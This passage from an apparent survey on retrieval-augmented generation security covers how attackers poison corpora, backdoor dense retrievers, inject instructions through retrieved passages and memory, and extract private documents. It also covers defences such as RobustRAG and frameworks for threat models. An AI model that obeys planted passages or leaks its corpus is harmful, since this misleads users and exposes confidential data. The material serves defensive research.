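Assumption 6, that the generator discounts bad passages, still fails for recent models. Thornton tested five of them in 15 scenarios each, using prompts that contained five harmless documents and two malicious ones. The malicious instructions influenced 7 of 15 answers from GPT-5.3 and 14 of 15 from Llama 4, with the other three models in between. Even the lowest rate is high, though 15 scenarios are too few to rank the models precisely.

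*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a defence in which the generator answers the question once from each passage alone, and abstains if the passage has no relevant information. The system then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt only the answer generated from it, so the defence does not rely on the generator to recognise a bad passage.

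For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote. Suppose it retrieves ten passages, of which six lead to the right answer, two lead to no answer and two are planted. The right answer wins by six votes to two, whatever the planted passages contain.

Xiang and colleagues prove that an answer is safe by counting only the votes from genuine passages. If the leading answer is ahead of the next by more votes than there are planted passages, no attack with that many passages can change the result. In the example, the right answer leads by six votes among the genuine passages, and the attacker can add only two.

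Each additional planted passage pushes the lowest-ranked genuine passage out of the top ten. The table shows what happens if the two abstaining passages rank lowest.

| Planted passages in the top ten | Genuine votes for the right answer | Genuine abstentions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 | Right answer guaranteed |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | Right answer guaranteed |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | Possible tie, no guarantee |
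| 8 | 2 | 0 | The attacker can win by eight votes to two |

If the abstaining passages ranked higher than two of the supporting ones, the guarantee would fail at four planted passages. Xiang and colleagues' certified accuracy fell to zero when the attacker controlled five of ten passages. In the original PoisonedRAG study, the attacker's texts filled almost the whole prompt, which no vote could withstand. The guarantee therefore depends on the retriever to keep most planted passages out. Xiang and colleagues consider this reasonable for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control all the top-ranked sites. It is less reasonable for a dense retriever over a corpus that outsiders can write to.

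A simple vote does not work for free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the generator write a final answer from these keywords alone. The threshold is a set share of the number of answers, excluding abstentions, up to a fixed maximum.

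Whether the defence removes a false keyword depends on the threshold. In the example above, eight answers did not abstain. The team's settings for short answers put the threshold at 20% of those answers, capped at three, so a keyword has to appear in at least 1.6 answers. A false name from both planted passages would pass and reach the final prompt. The settings for longer answers, 40% capped at four, raise the threshold to 3.2 and would remove the name. But higher thresholds also discard more correct keywords.

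Another version combines the answers during generation. At each step, it adds up the probabilities that the generator assigns to each possible next token when given each passage separately. Each passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, which limits how much an attacker can change the result.

The table gives results for Llama 2 on 100 questions from each dataset, using ten passages from Google Search with at most one of them malicious. RealtimeQA consists of questions about recent news.

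| Correct answers, % | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG, keywords | RobustRAG, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, no attack | 61 | 64 | 61 |
| RealtimeQA, PoisonedRAG attack | 9 | 64 | 60 |
| RealtimeQA, guaranteed | none | 34 | 31 |
| Natural Questions, no attack | 57 | 56 | 53 |
| Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG attack | 33 | 55 | 51 |
| Natural Questions, guaranteed | none | 31 | 36 |

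The guaranteed figures hold for any single planted passage, even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the question. On RealtimeQA, the keyword version answered 64% of questions correctly under a known attack and is guaranteed to answer at least 34% correctly, so its accuracy under the worst possible attack is between the two. No other defence in this section has such a guarantee.

However, an answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer, even if it also contains the attacker's false answer.

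RobustRAG reduces accuracy slightly on short questions and more on longer texts. When Llama 2 wrote biographies and a language model scored them out of 100, ordinary RAG averaged 71.8, compared with 62.2 for the keyword version and 70.6 for the token version in its more accurate setting. In timing tests with Mistral-7B, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG.

Answering from each passage separately also works poorly for questions that require facts from two documents. Grouping several passages would help, and in one test, groups of three removed a seven-point loss of accuracy. But larger groups mean fewer votes, so one planted passage corrupts a larger share of them. If only one document, such as a company's refund policy, holds the right answer, a single planted passage is enough to create a tie.

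### Controls on the corpus

An operator can also control what enters the corpus, who may read it and how to remove bad passages. These controls replace assumptions 2 and 3, that relevant passages are true and that their authors do not tailor them to the retriever. There is little research on these controls, and the survey by Xu and colleagues describes more designs than tests.

Provenance controls record where a passage came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Of the systems in the survey, D-RAG decentralises these records, and Proof-Carrying Answers uses cryptography to tie an answer to its evidence. Such records could reveal that someone replaced content after the operator approved it, for example on an expired domain. They show who published a statement but not whether it is true. A system can also give more weight to credible sources, as RA-RAG does. An attacker who knows this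 can use a source the operator already trusts, for example by posting on a popular forum or editing a Wikipedia article just before the next dump.

Admission checks take place before a passage enters the index. The operator might accept only listed sources, have staff review new documents, or hold them back for a while. Carlini and colleagues estimate that a one-day delay would catch most bad Wikipedia edits. The delay makes the index less current, and a patient attacker can write edits that take longer to notice. Strict lists of sources also leave out useful material, which creates more data voids.

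Access rights limit who can add documents and who can read them. AC-RAG, another system in the survey, checks whether a user is allowed to see each piece of retrieved knowledge. This protects confidential files from users without permission, but it would not by itself have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was presumably allowed to read both the malicious email and the internal files that the model could leak. Keeping outsiders' messages out of any prompt that contains confidential files would address that attack more directly, but it would make the assistant less useful for questions that need both.

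If a false passage gets in anyway, the operator has to find it. RAGForensics starts from a wrong answer and traces it to the passages responsible, so someone must first notice that the answer is wrong. Thornton proposes monitoring which questions retrieve each document:

share = retrievals for sensitive questions / ( retrievals for sensitive questions + retrievals for harmless ones )

If a document appears 18 times for questions about bypassing security and twice for others, the share of its appearances that come from security-bypass questions is 0.9. In Thornton's exploratory tests, a high share was the most consistent sign of a planted document across the two collections. A genuine manual on the same subject could also have a high share, so a person would need to check. An attacker who knows about the monitoring can lower this share by writing documents that also appear for harmless questions,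 though more people would then see them.

To remove a planted passage, the operator only has to delete it and its vector, without retraining the encoder. But the attacker can plant a reworded version the next day, and an agent that has already saved the false claim to its memory may keep using it in later sessions.

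## Why attacks on retrievers were studied late

Papers on retriever security often begin by saying that hardly anyone has studied the subject. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Passage Retrievers for Disseminating Misinformation* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024), an early version of a paper on grammar-error triggers, says that the vulnerability of retrievers to attack "remains unclear", and its introduction adds that the topic "has received limited attention" from natural language processing researchers. A later version keeps the remark about limited attention, but the abstract now calls the vulnerabilities "underexplored".

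NLP researchers largely neglected attacks on dense retrievers for about three years after DPR appeared, although some researchers had studied attacks on search. As of 2026, attacks on retrievers are still under-studied in some kinds of research but not in others.

### Attacks on search before dense retrieval

Researchers were publishing on web spam 15 years before DPR. *PRADA* (Wu and colleagues, 2022), an attack on neural ranking models, cites SpamRank, a 2005 method for detecting pages that use links to inflate their rank, and a 2011 survey of adversarial web search. Much of this work concerned links and repeated keywords. A dense retriever ignores links and does not count words, so the old detection methods reveal little about its weaknesses.

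Attacks on image retrieval came closer, because image retrievers can also compare learned vectors. Zhong and colleagues cite examples from 2019 and 2021.

Attacks on neural text rankers date from 2020 at the latest. In *One word at a time*, Raval and Verma (2020) attacked three models that compare the words of a query with the words of a document. None is a dense retriever. The attack used only the models' scores. For each test query, it replaced one word in each relevant document in the top five to push that document down the ranking.

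In the strongest version of the attack, a single replacement lowered all of these documents by at least one place. On MS MARCO, it lowered 87% and 89% of them by at least five places with two of the models, but only 11% with the third. Replacing a random word with a similar one lowered at least half of the documents by one place but almost none by five. In one case, the program inserted the word "wind" into a passage about wind power, and the passage fell 12 places for a question about wind. The models ranked only 50 documents per query, so the results are weak evidence about search in a large corpus.

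Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, moved documents up the rankings instead. They generated text that is unrelated to a query but that a model scores as similar to it. Adding this text to irrelevant documents moved their median rank from 1,000 to around 10. In a test on suggested replies in a conversation, the generated text ranked first 99% of the time, or 86% when it also had to read naturally, a constraint meant to get it past perplexity filters.

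In the year DPR came out, an NLP paper by Song and colleagues described an attack whose targets include models that compare texts by their vectors, as dense retrievers do.

But the attacks in both studies from 2020 target one query at a time, and the studies measure how far a particular document moves for that query. If an attacker edits 100 documents for 100 known queries and moves every one into the top ten, the success rate is 100%, but it doesn't measure what happens when a user words the question differently. Neither study determined how many questions a few new passages could affect in a corpus of millions.

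### Three years between DPR and broad attacks

By 2021, a year after DPR appeared, researchers had shown that dense retrievers often fail on rare names and unfamiliar subjects even when no one is attacking them. No attack designed to work on unseen questions appeared until 2023, when Zhong and colleagues published one. They wrote that it "remains unclear to what extent we can safely deploy dense retrievers".

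In 2023, a paper at CIKM, an information-retrieval conference, presented an attack on dense retrievers that doesn't require access to the model. The same authors presented an attack on neural rankers that year at SIGIR, another information-retrieval conference. *Rag and Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) cites the two papers together.

NLP researchers had attacked other kinds of system much earlier. Song and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which Jia and Liang inserted a sentence into a paragraph and made a question-answering system take its answer from that sentence. HotFlip, which Zhong and colleagues later adapted, appeared in 2018 as an attack on text classifiers. Researchers therefore had the idea of planting text and a way to optimise it before DPR existed.

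Long and colleagues' complaint about limited attention is fair for 2020 to 2023, though Song and colleagues' work is a partial exception. The complaint was already becoming outdated in 2024, when PoisonedRAG and GASLITE also appeared. It was more accurate for backdoors. Long and colleagues call their attack the first of its kind on dense retrieval, and the closest earlier work they cite is a 2023 backdoor for image retrieval.

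Authors also have an incentive to call their subject neglected, because doing so makes their work look more important. Raval and Verma wrote in 2020 that "little work has been done" to test ranking models in this way. Such remarks are weak evidence of neglect unless a count of the literature supports them.

### What researchers had studied by 2026

Xu and colleagues counted 135 works in their survey of RAG security, which covers May 2020 to April 2026. They sorted the works by main contribution into 64 on attacks, 56 on defences and 15 on evaluation. The table shows where in the system each attack or defence first acts.

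| Where it first acts | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus, before retrieval | 42 | 4 |
| Retrieval | 5 | 12 |
| Retrieved text in the prompt | 1 | 21 |
| Private content of the corpus | 16 | 19 |
| Total | 64 | 56 |

These figures cover only part of the literature. Xu and colleagues' search returned 17,256 records, or 8,262 after they merged duplicates and dropped records without an abstract. A language model then screened titles, abstracts and full texts, which left 552 eligible works. Experts chose 132 of these, about 24%, and the team added three more from citations. If only 20 of the 420 works the experts left out were about protecting the corpus, the number of such defences would rise from four to 24. Xu and colleagues say that their observations show patterns and are not exact measurements of the field.

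The selection represents research on dense retrievers particularly poorly. Its 64 attacks do not include Zhong and colleagues' corpus poisoning or Long and colleagues' grammar backdoor. One likely reason is that the search required a term for RAG in the title or abstract, and both papers' abstracts discuss only dense retrieval.

The count of five attacks on retrieval also understates the research on attacking retrievers, because the 42 attacks on the corpus include much of the work on weaknesses of dense retrievers. Of the five, three alter the user's query or its vector, and two plant a backdoor in the retriever. Xu and colleagues count GASLITE under the corpus because the attacker acts there first, although its whole purpose is to exploit an encoder. They also count Clop and Teglia's backdoored retrievers there.

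RAG security as a whole is no longer neglected, with 552 eligible works. Xu and colleagues compare their survey with 13 earlier ones, four of which mainly concern the security or privacy of outside knowledge. New attacks on retrievers continue to appear. *Someone Hid It* (2026) studies attacks on retrievers built on large language models, where the attacker knows neither the model's weights nor the user's query. Its tests include text that makes a document rank lower, which was also Raval and Verma's aim with older models.

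### Three mismatches between attacks and defences

Xu and colleagues argue that defences lag behind attacks in three ways. The largest gap by count is what they call a target mismatch. Of the 64 attacks, 31 either target questions the attacker cannot know in advance or try to extract as much as possible from a corpus whose contents the attacker does not know. Only two of the 56 defences and one of the 15 evaluation studies mainly address such attacks.

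The gap is even wider for poisoning, because both of those defences protect private data. One replaces the corpus with synthetic text, and the other limits what an attacker can piece together from many answers. The evaluation study also concerns data extraction. So none of the 56 defences counts as protection against passages that target unknown future questions.

Xu and colleagues classify defences by the attacks they were built for or tested on, so a defence may also work against passages aimed at unknown questions. A perplexity filter, for example, examines a passage before anyone asks a question, so it might stop these passages as well as those aimed at a known question. The main thing missing is a test of whether defences work for all the questions people might ask about a subject. A defence could protect 95 of 100 known questions and still fail for most new wordings.

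Although 42 attacks begin in the corpus, only four defences act there. Two record or verify where information comes from, and the other two trace a bad answer back to the text responsible. Most defences act only after the planted text is in the index. They can still counter corpus attacks, as RobustRAG does by answering from each passage separately. But they have to work on every question, whereas removing a planted passage from the corpus protects all questions at once.

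The low count may partly reflect what researchers choose to publish as RAG security. Operators can use ordinary administrative controls, such as staff review, edit permissions and lists of approved sources, without anyone publishing a paper about them. This is an inference, since the survey does not cover what operators do.

The signal mismatch arises because many defences look for text that is odd or poorly supported by other passages, while newer attacks use fluent text that fits the corpus. Defences that compare passages often also assume that malicious ones are a minority. The failures of perplexity filters against adaptive attacks support the mismatch, though Xu and colleagues give no count for it. They suggest relying more on where a passage came from, how it behaves across many queries and how much it changes the answer.

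### Explanations for the delay

None of these papers investigates why broad attacks on dense retrievers took until 2023, so every explanation rests partly on inference.

Text is hard to optimise because words, unlike pixels, do not have continuous values. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but there is no word halfway between "loan" and "bank". Zhong and colleagues give this as the reason that attacks on image retrieval do not carry over to text, and Long and colleagues say the same of image backdoors.

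Song and colleagues had found a way around this by 2020. For each position in the text, their program keeps a score z for every word in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of word w = exp(z_w / τ) / sum of exp(z_v / τ) over all words v

The model reads a weighted average of the words' input vectors, so the program can change the scores gradually to raise the similarity. The number τ controls how much the words blend. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at τ = 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At τ = 0.25 they are about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.00, so the blend is almost a single word. A second search then replaces the blends with real words. Song and colleagues report that their attacks worked better than HotFlip.

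The difficulty of optimising discrete text explains little of the delay. Zhong and colleagues' attack combined HotFlip and k-means clustering, which both predate DPR, so someone could have run a similar attack as soon as Karpukhin and colleagues released DPR. The difficulty may better explain why many attacks used simple optimisation methods.

Another explanation is that benchmarks are scored on average accuracy. Long and colleagues' results show that the usual measures hide attacks. They report both ordinary top-k accuracy and "safe" accuracy, which counts a question only if the results include a correct passage and no planted one. For their backdoored DPR on TriviaQA, with 50 results per question, ordinary accuracy fell from 83.6% on clean questions to 77.4% on ungrammatical ones, while safe accuracy fell from 80.0% to 22.3%. A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would see a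 modest loss from bad grammar and miss the planted passages in most of the lists.

The published measures may have held back research on attacks, though this is an inference. Developers compete on those measures, and resisting an attack would not have improved a retriever's score on any of them. But text classifiers also had accuracy benchmarks, and researchers attacked those classifiers early.

Frozen corpora could have had a similar effect, though the evidence for this is also indirect. Teams that work on a frozen corpus never have to deal with a hostile author, which may explain why people did not think of the problem. However, frozen corpora did not prevent research on attacks. They make it easier, because anyone can add passages to a frozen corpus and compare the results, as Zhong and colleagues did.

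Some evidence suggests that separate research communities missed each other's work. The later version of Long and colleagues' paper does not cite Raval and Verma, Song and colleagues, *PRADA* or the CIKM paper, although all of them attack search or ranking models. The communities also used the same terms differently. A 2020 security conference paper has "corpus poisoning" in its title, but the corpus is the text from which a model learns word meanings. Zhong and colleagues classify the paper as training-data poisoning, while Long and colleagues cite it as an example of corpus poisoning against retrieval systems.

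One bibliography is limited evidence, since authors leave out relevant work for many reasons. Zhong and colleagues also published at an NLP conference, but they cite both studies from 2020, so the separation was incomplete. It better explains why later authors overstated the neglect than why attacks on retrievers were studied late.

One documented reason that retrievers were tested superficially is that researchers focused on the generator. Ben-Tov and Sharif write that studies of RAG often concentrate on misleading the language model and relax the conditions for retrieval. Some assume that the retriever returns the malicious text. This focus cannot explain much of the delay before 2023, when the study that introduced indirect prompt injection appeared. Since then, interest in generators has probably led to more research on retrieval, though some of it tests the retriever less carefully as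 a result.

Attackers and researchers may also have had less reason to take an interest in retrievers before chatbots that search the web became common, because fewer people relied on dense retrieval over text that strangers could edit. None of these papers tests this simpler explanation.

### Weak attacks and an unusual retriever

Ben-Tov and Sharif mainly criticize the studies that did appear for giving a poor picture of how vulnerable retrievers are. They say earlier attacks targeted either a single query or all queries at once, but not the queries about one subject. They also say the attacks relied on repeating the query or on basic versions of HotFlip, and that most studies tested few retrievers.

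Their own tests support the point about weak attacks. For four of the nine retrievers they tested, the table shows how often a planted passage reached the top ten when the attacker knew the exact query.

| Top-10 success for one known query, % | Repeating the query | Zhong and colleagues' method | GASLITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 96.1 | 49.0 | 100 |
| E5 | 58.8 | 35.3 | 100 |
| GTR-T5 | 56.9 | 27.5 | 100 |
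| MiniLM | 33.3 | 100 | 100 |

On three of the nine retrievers, the earlier optimisation method did worse than repeating the query. A researcher who used only that method would have concluded that E5 resists about two-thirds of such attacks and that MiniLM is much easier to attack than Contriever. Failed attacks in earlier studies are therefore weak evidence that a retriever is secure.

The choice of retriever can also make attacks look more effective than they would be against other systems. In the GASLITE attacks on a whole subject, Contriever was far more vulnerable than any retriever outside its family. PoisonedRAG's main experiment and the 2025 benchmark of 13 attacks both used Contriever, so their results may exaggerate how easily planted text would reach the prompt in other systems. However, PoisonedRAG's texts begin with the user's question and should rank highly with most encoders.

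The criticism applies only partly to Zhong and colleagues, who tested six retrievers. Their results already showed that Contriever was a poor choice as the only test model. Ben-Tov and Sharif also point out that studies rarely considered a model's popularity, which matters because an attack on a widely used encoder works against many systems.

*SentAttack* (2026) criticises most attacks on dense retrievers for assuming that the attacker can see a long ranked list, such as the top 100 documents or the top 1,000 passages for MS MARCO. A deployed RAG system retrieves far fewer, so *SentAttack* limits the attacker to ten results per search and gathers more information by searching repeatedly.

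The two criticisms are compatible because they concern different questions. GASLITE gives the attacker the model's weights to find out how badly a retriever can fail, so a weak search method would make the retriever look safer than it is. *SentAttack* examines what an outsider could do, and giving that outsider 1,000 ranked results would overstate how practical the attack is.

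## What a threat model for retrievers should contain

A threat model defines what a system protects, from whom, what access and knowledge the attacker has, and what counts as a breach. An attack's success rate means little without these details, because it can vary widely for the same encoder. Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack on all-MiniLM-L6-v2 always succeeded when they knew the query, but reached fewer than 1% of unseen queries when they targeted all subjects.

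### Nine fields

Security engineers usually divide what a system protects into integrity (the results and answers are correct), availability (the system answers legitimate questions) and confidentiality (secret documents stay secret). A threat model that covers only one of these can hide a trade-off. For example, if a generator refuses to answer whenever its passages disagree, a planted lie no longer produces a false answer, but anyone who can plant a contradiction can stop the system from answering.

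The attacker may be an outside author whose text the system indexes, an insider who can edit documents, a supplier who publishes the encoder, or a user who types questions. The same result can be harmless or serious depending on who causes it. Users who trick the system into giving a false answer mostly mislead themselves, but if they get it to print a confidential file, they harm the file's owner.

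A threat model should state the point of entry, which is where the attacker can read or change something, such as the corpus, the training data, the query or the stored vectors. An operator who leaves it out may put a control in the wrong place. For example, checking every new document does not protect against an encoder that someone tampered with before the operator downloaded it.

A threat model should state separately what the attacker knows about the model, the corpus and the queries. "White-box" usually refers only to the model. Someone who attacks a popular open encoder typically has all its weights, can read part of the corpus and has to guess the queries. Knowledge of one of the three can decide whether an attack works. Thornton's planted documents, for example, succeeded only when he had optimised them with the right encoder.

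A threat model should state the attacker's budget both as a number of passages and as a percentage of the corpus. The grammar-error backdoor's 0.048% is about 10,000 passages in Wikipedia but only about two in a 4,000-passage company index. The number determines how much work the attacker must do. The percentage gives a rough idea of how much genuine text competes with the planted text, but it can mislead, because five planted passages can fill a five-passage prompt whatever the size of the corpus. Some attacks also need budgets in other units, such as altered training pairs or queries to the system.

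An attacker can target one known query, all queries about a subject, or all queries. On MiniLM, attacks on a single subject fell between the two extremes above.

An attack's stealth depends on who or what inspects the text. Active moderators would remove optimised gibberish from a forum, but it could stay for years in an index that a crawler fills and nobody reads. A threat model should therefore specify whether the attack has to get past a filter, a moderator, a user who opens the source or an operator who reads the logs.

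An attack can count as successful if it gets a planted passage into the results, changes the answer or causes a harmful action. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, optimised gibberish filled the prompt but almost never changed the answer, so a study that measured only retrieval would have reported a nearly perfect attack.

The last field records what the defender can see and change. A company that rents its generator can't use a defence that reads the generator's internal activity. Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that operators are less able to monitor systems on phones and other small devices. A defence based on query logs may be impossible there, although the same design keeps those queries private.

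### Four published schemes

Xu and colleagues created a classification called SLOT for their survey of RAG security. It gives each attack one of four surfaces:

- S1, poisoning of the corpus before retrieval;
- S2, manipulation of the query, the ranking or the retriever;
- S3, exploitation of retrieved text once it is in the prompt;
- S4, extraction of private content.

Each defence gets the matching layer, from L1 to L4. Two more labels record the objective (integrity, availability or confidentiality) and the target, which is either T1, a fixed target that the attacker knows beforehand, or T2, an effect across unknown future queries or unknown documents. PoisonedRAG, for example, is labelled S1, integrity, T1.

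The labels omit the attacker's knowledge and budget, so Xu and colleagues also propose a longer reporting card that covers both, along with the victim's configuration, whether the attacker knew about the defence, and how much the defence reduces usefulness and speed. The card's target label is still coarse. An attack on all questions about phones and an attack on all questions both count as T2, although the first is far easier on most encoders.

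*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) starts from the deployed system and links each part that is open to attack to the attacks it allows, the weakness each attack exploits, the resulting risk, and the effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. For example, document ingestion allows corpus poisoning, which exploits a standard software weakness (insufficient verification of data authenticity) and damages the integrity of the corpus. The catalogue lists 11 possible mitigations for this case. In total, it draws on 43 publications and contains 38 attacks, 41 risks and 72 mitigations.

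An operator describes a system by six properties: the type of RAG, the source of its documents, its network exposure, whether it has memory, where the language model runs, and whether it can take actions. Simple rules then remove or relabel risks. For a shopping search engine that handles images, takes documents from the open web, and uses a cloud model, the rules remove one of the 41 risks and mark three as worse.

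The catalogue covers some threats much more thinly than others. Of its 16 poisoning attacks, 14 map only to the weakness named above, so the weakness label can't separate attacks that need different defences. When an operator lets the system take actions, the rules add a new attack surface but no new risks, because the catalogue has no attack for that surface. An assistant that can send emails therefore gets the same list of risks as one that can't.

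In *RAG Security and Privacy*, Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025) divide attackers into four types, based on whether they can see inside the models and whether they already know some of the training data or documents.

| | Knows none of the data | Knows some or all of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the system's outputs | Unaware Observer | Aware Observer |
| Sees inside the models | Unaware Insider | Aware Insider |

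They also define three attacks formally. For poisoning, D is the original corpus and D_poi the set of planted documents. The attack succeeds for a trigger query q* if the retriever returns at least one planted document:

R(q*, D ∪ D_poi) ∩ D_poi ≠ ∅

This definition makes the retrieval step precise, but it counts an attack as successful even if the retrieved text is useless gibberish. Arzanipour and colleagues describe the planted set as small, but the definition doesn't limit its size, and an attacker who could add a million documents would succeed easily. None of the four types specifies whether the attacker can add documents.

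OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, lists five in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*: unauthorised access, leaks between groups that share a database, embedding inversion, data poisoning, and changes in the model's behaviour. The last can happen without an attacker. In OWASP's example, a model gives less sympathetic advice about student debt once it answers from retrieved text.

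The poisoning example is a CV with hidden white text that tells the model to recommend the candidate. The retriever works correctly here, since a recruiter who asks about the candidate should get the CV. None of the entry's three scenarios involves text that someone wrote to raise its rank. The entry's advice is sensible (access controls, checked sources, reviews of combined data and logs), but an operator could follow all of it without learning how easily a planted passage reaches the prompt.

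OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the full list in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the entry on vectors is now ninth of ten. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, reports that the entry moved down from eighth and kept the same scope.

The table compares the schemes field by field.

| Field | SLOT | Meta-model | Arzanipour and colleagues | OWASP, 2025 entry |
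|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is protected | All three properties | All three, plus five assets such as the corpus and the output | Confidentiality and integrity | Confidentiality and integrity |
| Who attacks | No | No separate entry | Observer or insider | Some examples |
| Point of entry | Four surfaces | Eight surfaces | In the attack definitions only | Some examples |
| Knowledge | On the card | No separate entry | Yes, for models and data | No |
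| Budget | On the card | No separate entry | No | No |
| Known or unknown queries | Yes, two classes | No separate entry | A trigger query or trigger words | No |
| Stealth | No | No separate entry | No | Hidden text in one scenario |
| Measure of success | On the card | Type of harm, without a measure | Yes, for each attack | No |
| What the defender can see and change | Defence layers, and the victim's configuration on the card | Six properties and 72 mitigations | Possible defences only | Four groups of measures |

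SLOT's card is the most useful starting point for reporting an experiment, but it needs entries for the attacker's identity and for stealth. The meta-model suits an operator who wants a list of risks, but it can't show which are likely.

### Attacks that fit no single category

Long and colleagues' grammar-error backdoor has two points of entry, because the attacker must control a fifth of the training data and plant thousands of passages in the corpus. In SLOT, Xu and colleagues assign each work one primary surface, the point where its central attack first acts. This places Clop and Teglia's backdoored retrievers under S1 (corpus poisoning) and TrojanRAG under S2 (manipulation of retrieval), although both attacks tamper with a retriever and rely on malicious text in the corpus. Xu and colleagues also record secondary surfaces but leave them out of their counts.

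The difficulty arises because SLOT follows a document from its source to the final answer, and training the encoder is not a stage on that path. The other schemes have similar problems. Nouyep and colleagues model attacks one at a time and leave training-time attacks out of scope. The poisoning definition by Arzanipour and colleagues assumes the attacker leaves the retriever untouched. OWASP would divide the attack among its entries on supply chains, data and model poisoning, and vectors. Palanisamy and colleagues recognise the problem by including a class for compound attacks that cross several layers, but the name of the class doesn't show what a particular attack needs.

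A threat model can avoid this by listing every kind of access an attack requires and joining them with "and" or "or". The grammar backdoor needs access to both the training data and the corpus, so an operator can stop it by blocking either one. If an attacker could plant a false statement through either a forum or email, the operator would have to block both.

An outsider who attacks an open encoder is another awkward case. Arzanipour and colleagues count anyone with full or partial access to model internals as a white-box attacker, and they associate such attackers with insiders and leaks. If the retriever is MiniLM, an outsider who downloads its weights counts as an "Unaware Insider". An outsider who has also read a public part of the corpus counts as an "Aware Insider", the strongest of the four types. So does an employee who can copy the whole vector store, although the two have very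 different capabilities.

The schemes also differ on where to put membership inference, in which an attacker tries to learn whether a given document is in the corpus. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists it as an attack on the generator, Nouyep and colleagues link it to the retrieval surface, and Xu and colleagues put it under private extraction. Each choice is reasonable, because the attacker enters through the question box, the secret is in the corpus, and the leak appears in the generator's answer. Recording these three places separately removes the disagreement and shows the operator three places to intervene.

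### What answers reveal about the corpus

Someone who has neither the encoder nor the stored vectors can still learn about a private corpus by asking questions. The mere presence of a document can be sensitive, such as a patient's record in a hospital's index or a report on an unannounced fault in a manufacturer's index.

Xu and colleagues describe several methods of membership inference, which tests whether a system has access to a particular document. Some attackers use a crafted prompt to ask about the document, while others compare the system's answer with the document's text. Attackers can also ask specific questions that the system could answer only if it had the document. For example, if an assistant can give the date and batch number from an unpublished fault report, it probably has access to the report.

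Arzanipour and colleagues define the attack as a game:

1. A referee flips a fair coin, and picks a document from the corpus if it lands one way or from outside the corpus if it lands the other.
2. The attacker submits a question.
3. The attacker receives the system's answer and the document, and guesses whether the document is in the corpus.

The system protects membership if no practical attacker does noticeably better than 50%. The game can understate the danger because the attacker gets only one question, whereas a real user can ask many. If each question gave a correct guess 60% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 68% of the time over five questions and about 98% over 101. In practice the errors would overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but a threat model still needs to state how many questions the attacker can ask.

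Using a fair coin to decide whether the test document comes from the corpus can make an attack look more accurate than it would be in practice. Suppose an attack recognises 80% of the documents in the corpus and wrongly flags 10% of those outside it. It is right 85% of the time in the game, where half the documents are in the corpus. If an attacker tries it on 1,000 candidate documents of which ten are in the corpus, it flags eight of these and 99 others, so only 7.5% of the documents it flags are in the corpus. A better measure is the share of corpus documents the attack finds at a fixed, low false-positive rate.

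As a defence, Arzanipour and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the retriever's scores to achieve differential privacy, a guarantee that one document has little effect on the results. For any set S of possible results and any document d*, the guarantee requires

P[ R(q, D) in S ] ≤ e^ε · P[ R(q, D without d*) in S ] + δ

where ε sets how much the probabilities may differ and δ is a very small allowance for failure. The proposal doesn't work as they describe it. Let S be all the results that include d*. A retriever can't return a document it doesn't have, so the probability on the right is zero, and the retriever may return d* with a probability of at most δ. It could then almost never return any given document, however relevant. Noise in the scores can't fix this. An operator would have to apply the guarantee to the answer, by limiting how much any one document can change it, and Xu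 and colleagues list several defences that add privacy during generation.

Datastore extraction aims to recover the stored text itself. In the version Arzanipour and colleagues formalise, the attacker's query combines an anchor, which steers the retriever to documents on some topic, with a command to the generator to repeat what it has received. The attack succeeds if the answer is similar enough to one of the retrieved documents. According to earlier work they cite, instructing the generator not to copy its sources helps only marginally.

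Newer attacks don't need an obvious command. IKEA, one of the methods in the survey, draws out the content with questions that look harmless, and RAGCRAWLER follows links between subjects to reach new parts of the corpus. An idealised calculation shows why the number of questions matters. Suppose a corpus has 4,000 secret passages, each question retrieves five of them at random, and the generator repeats all five. After m questions, the attacker can expect to have recovered a share of

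1 − (1 − 5/4000)^m

which is about 12% after 100 questions and 71% after 1,000. A real attack would probably recover less, because questions retrieve the same popular passages again and again and generators often summarise. A limit on questions per user slows extraction but doesn't stop someone with many accounts.

Published success rates for these attacks are hard to combine into one estimate. Xu and colleagues point out that some studies report exact matches, others the share of personal details recovered, and others AUC, the probability that the attack rates a random member above a random non-member. If one system has an AUC of 0.9 and another has an exact-match rate of 20%, we can't tell from those figures which leaks more. The survey recommends reporting the share of the corpus recovered and the number of questions needed to recover it.

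*The Good and the Bad*, a 2024 study that the survey covers, found that RAG can leak the corpus but can also make the generator less likely to reveal some of its memorised training data.

### Manipulated queries and shared memory

An attacker can also change the query instead of the corpus. GGPP adds optimised words to a known query so that the retriever returns false documents, and RAG-Pull shifts queries towards code that the attacker has chosen. A threat model for these attacks has to include a way for the attacker to alter someone else's query. A shared prompt template or a malicious browser extension could plausibly provide this access. Without it, the attacker can only spoil their own results.

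Agents often save notes and retrieve them in later sessions, so their memory is a corpus that they write themselves. Xu and colleagues cite three attacks (AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA) that plant records to influence an agent's later retrieval, plans or actions. If several users share one memory, anyone who can get the agent to save a false note may affect the answers other users receive. A test that ends with the conversation would miss these effects, so the threat model has to measure an attack's success in later sessions and across users.

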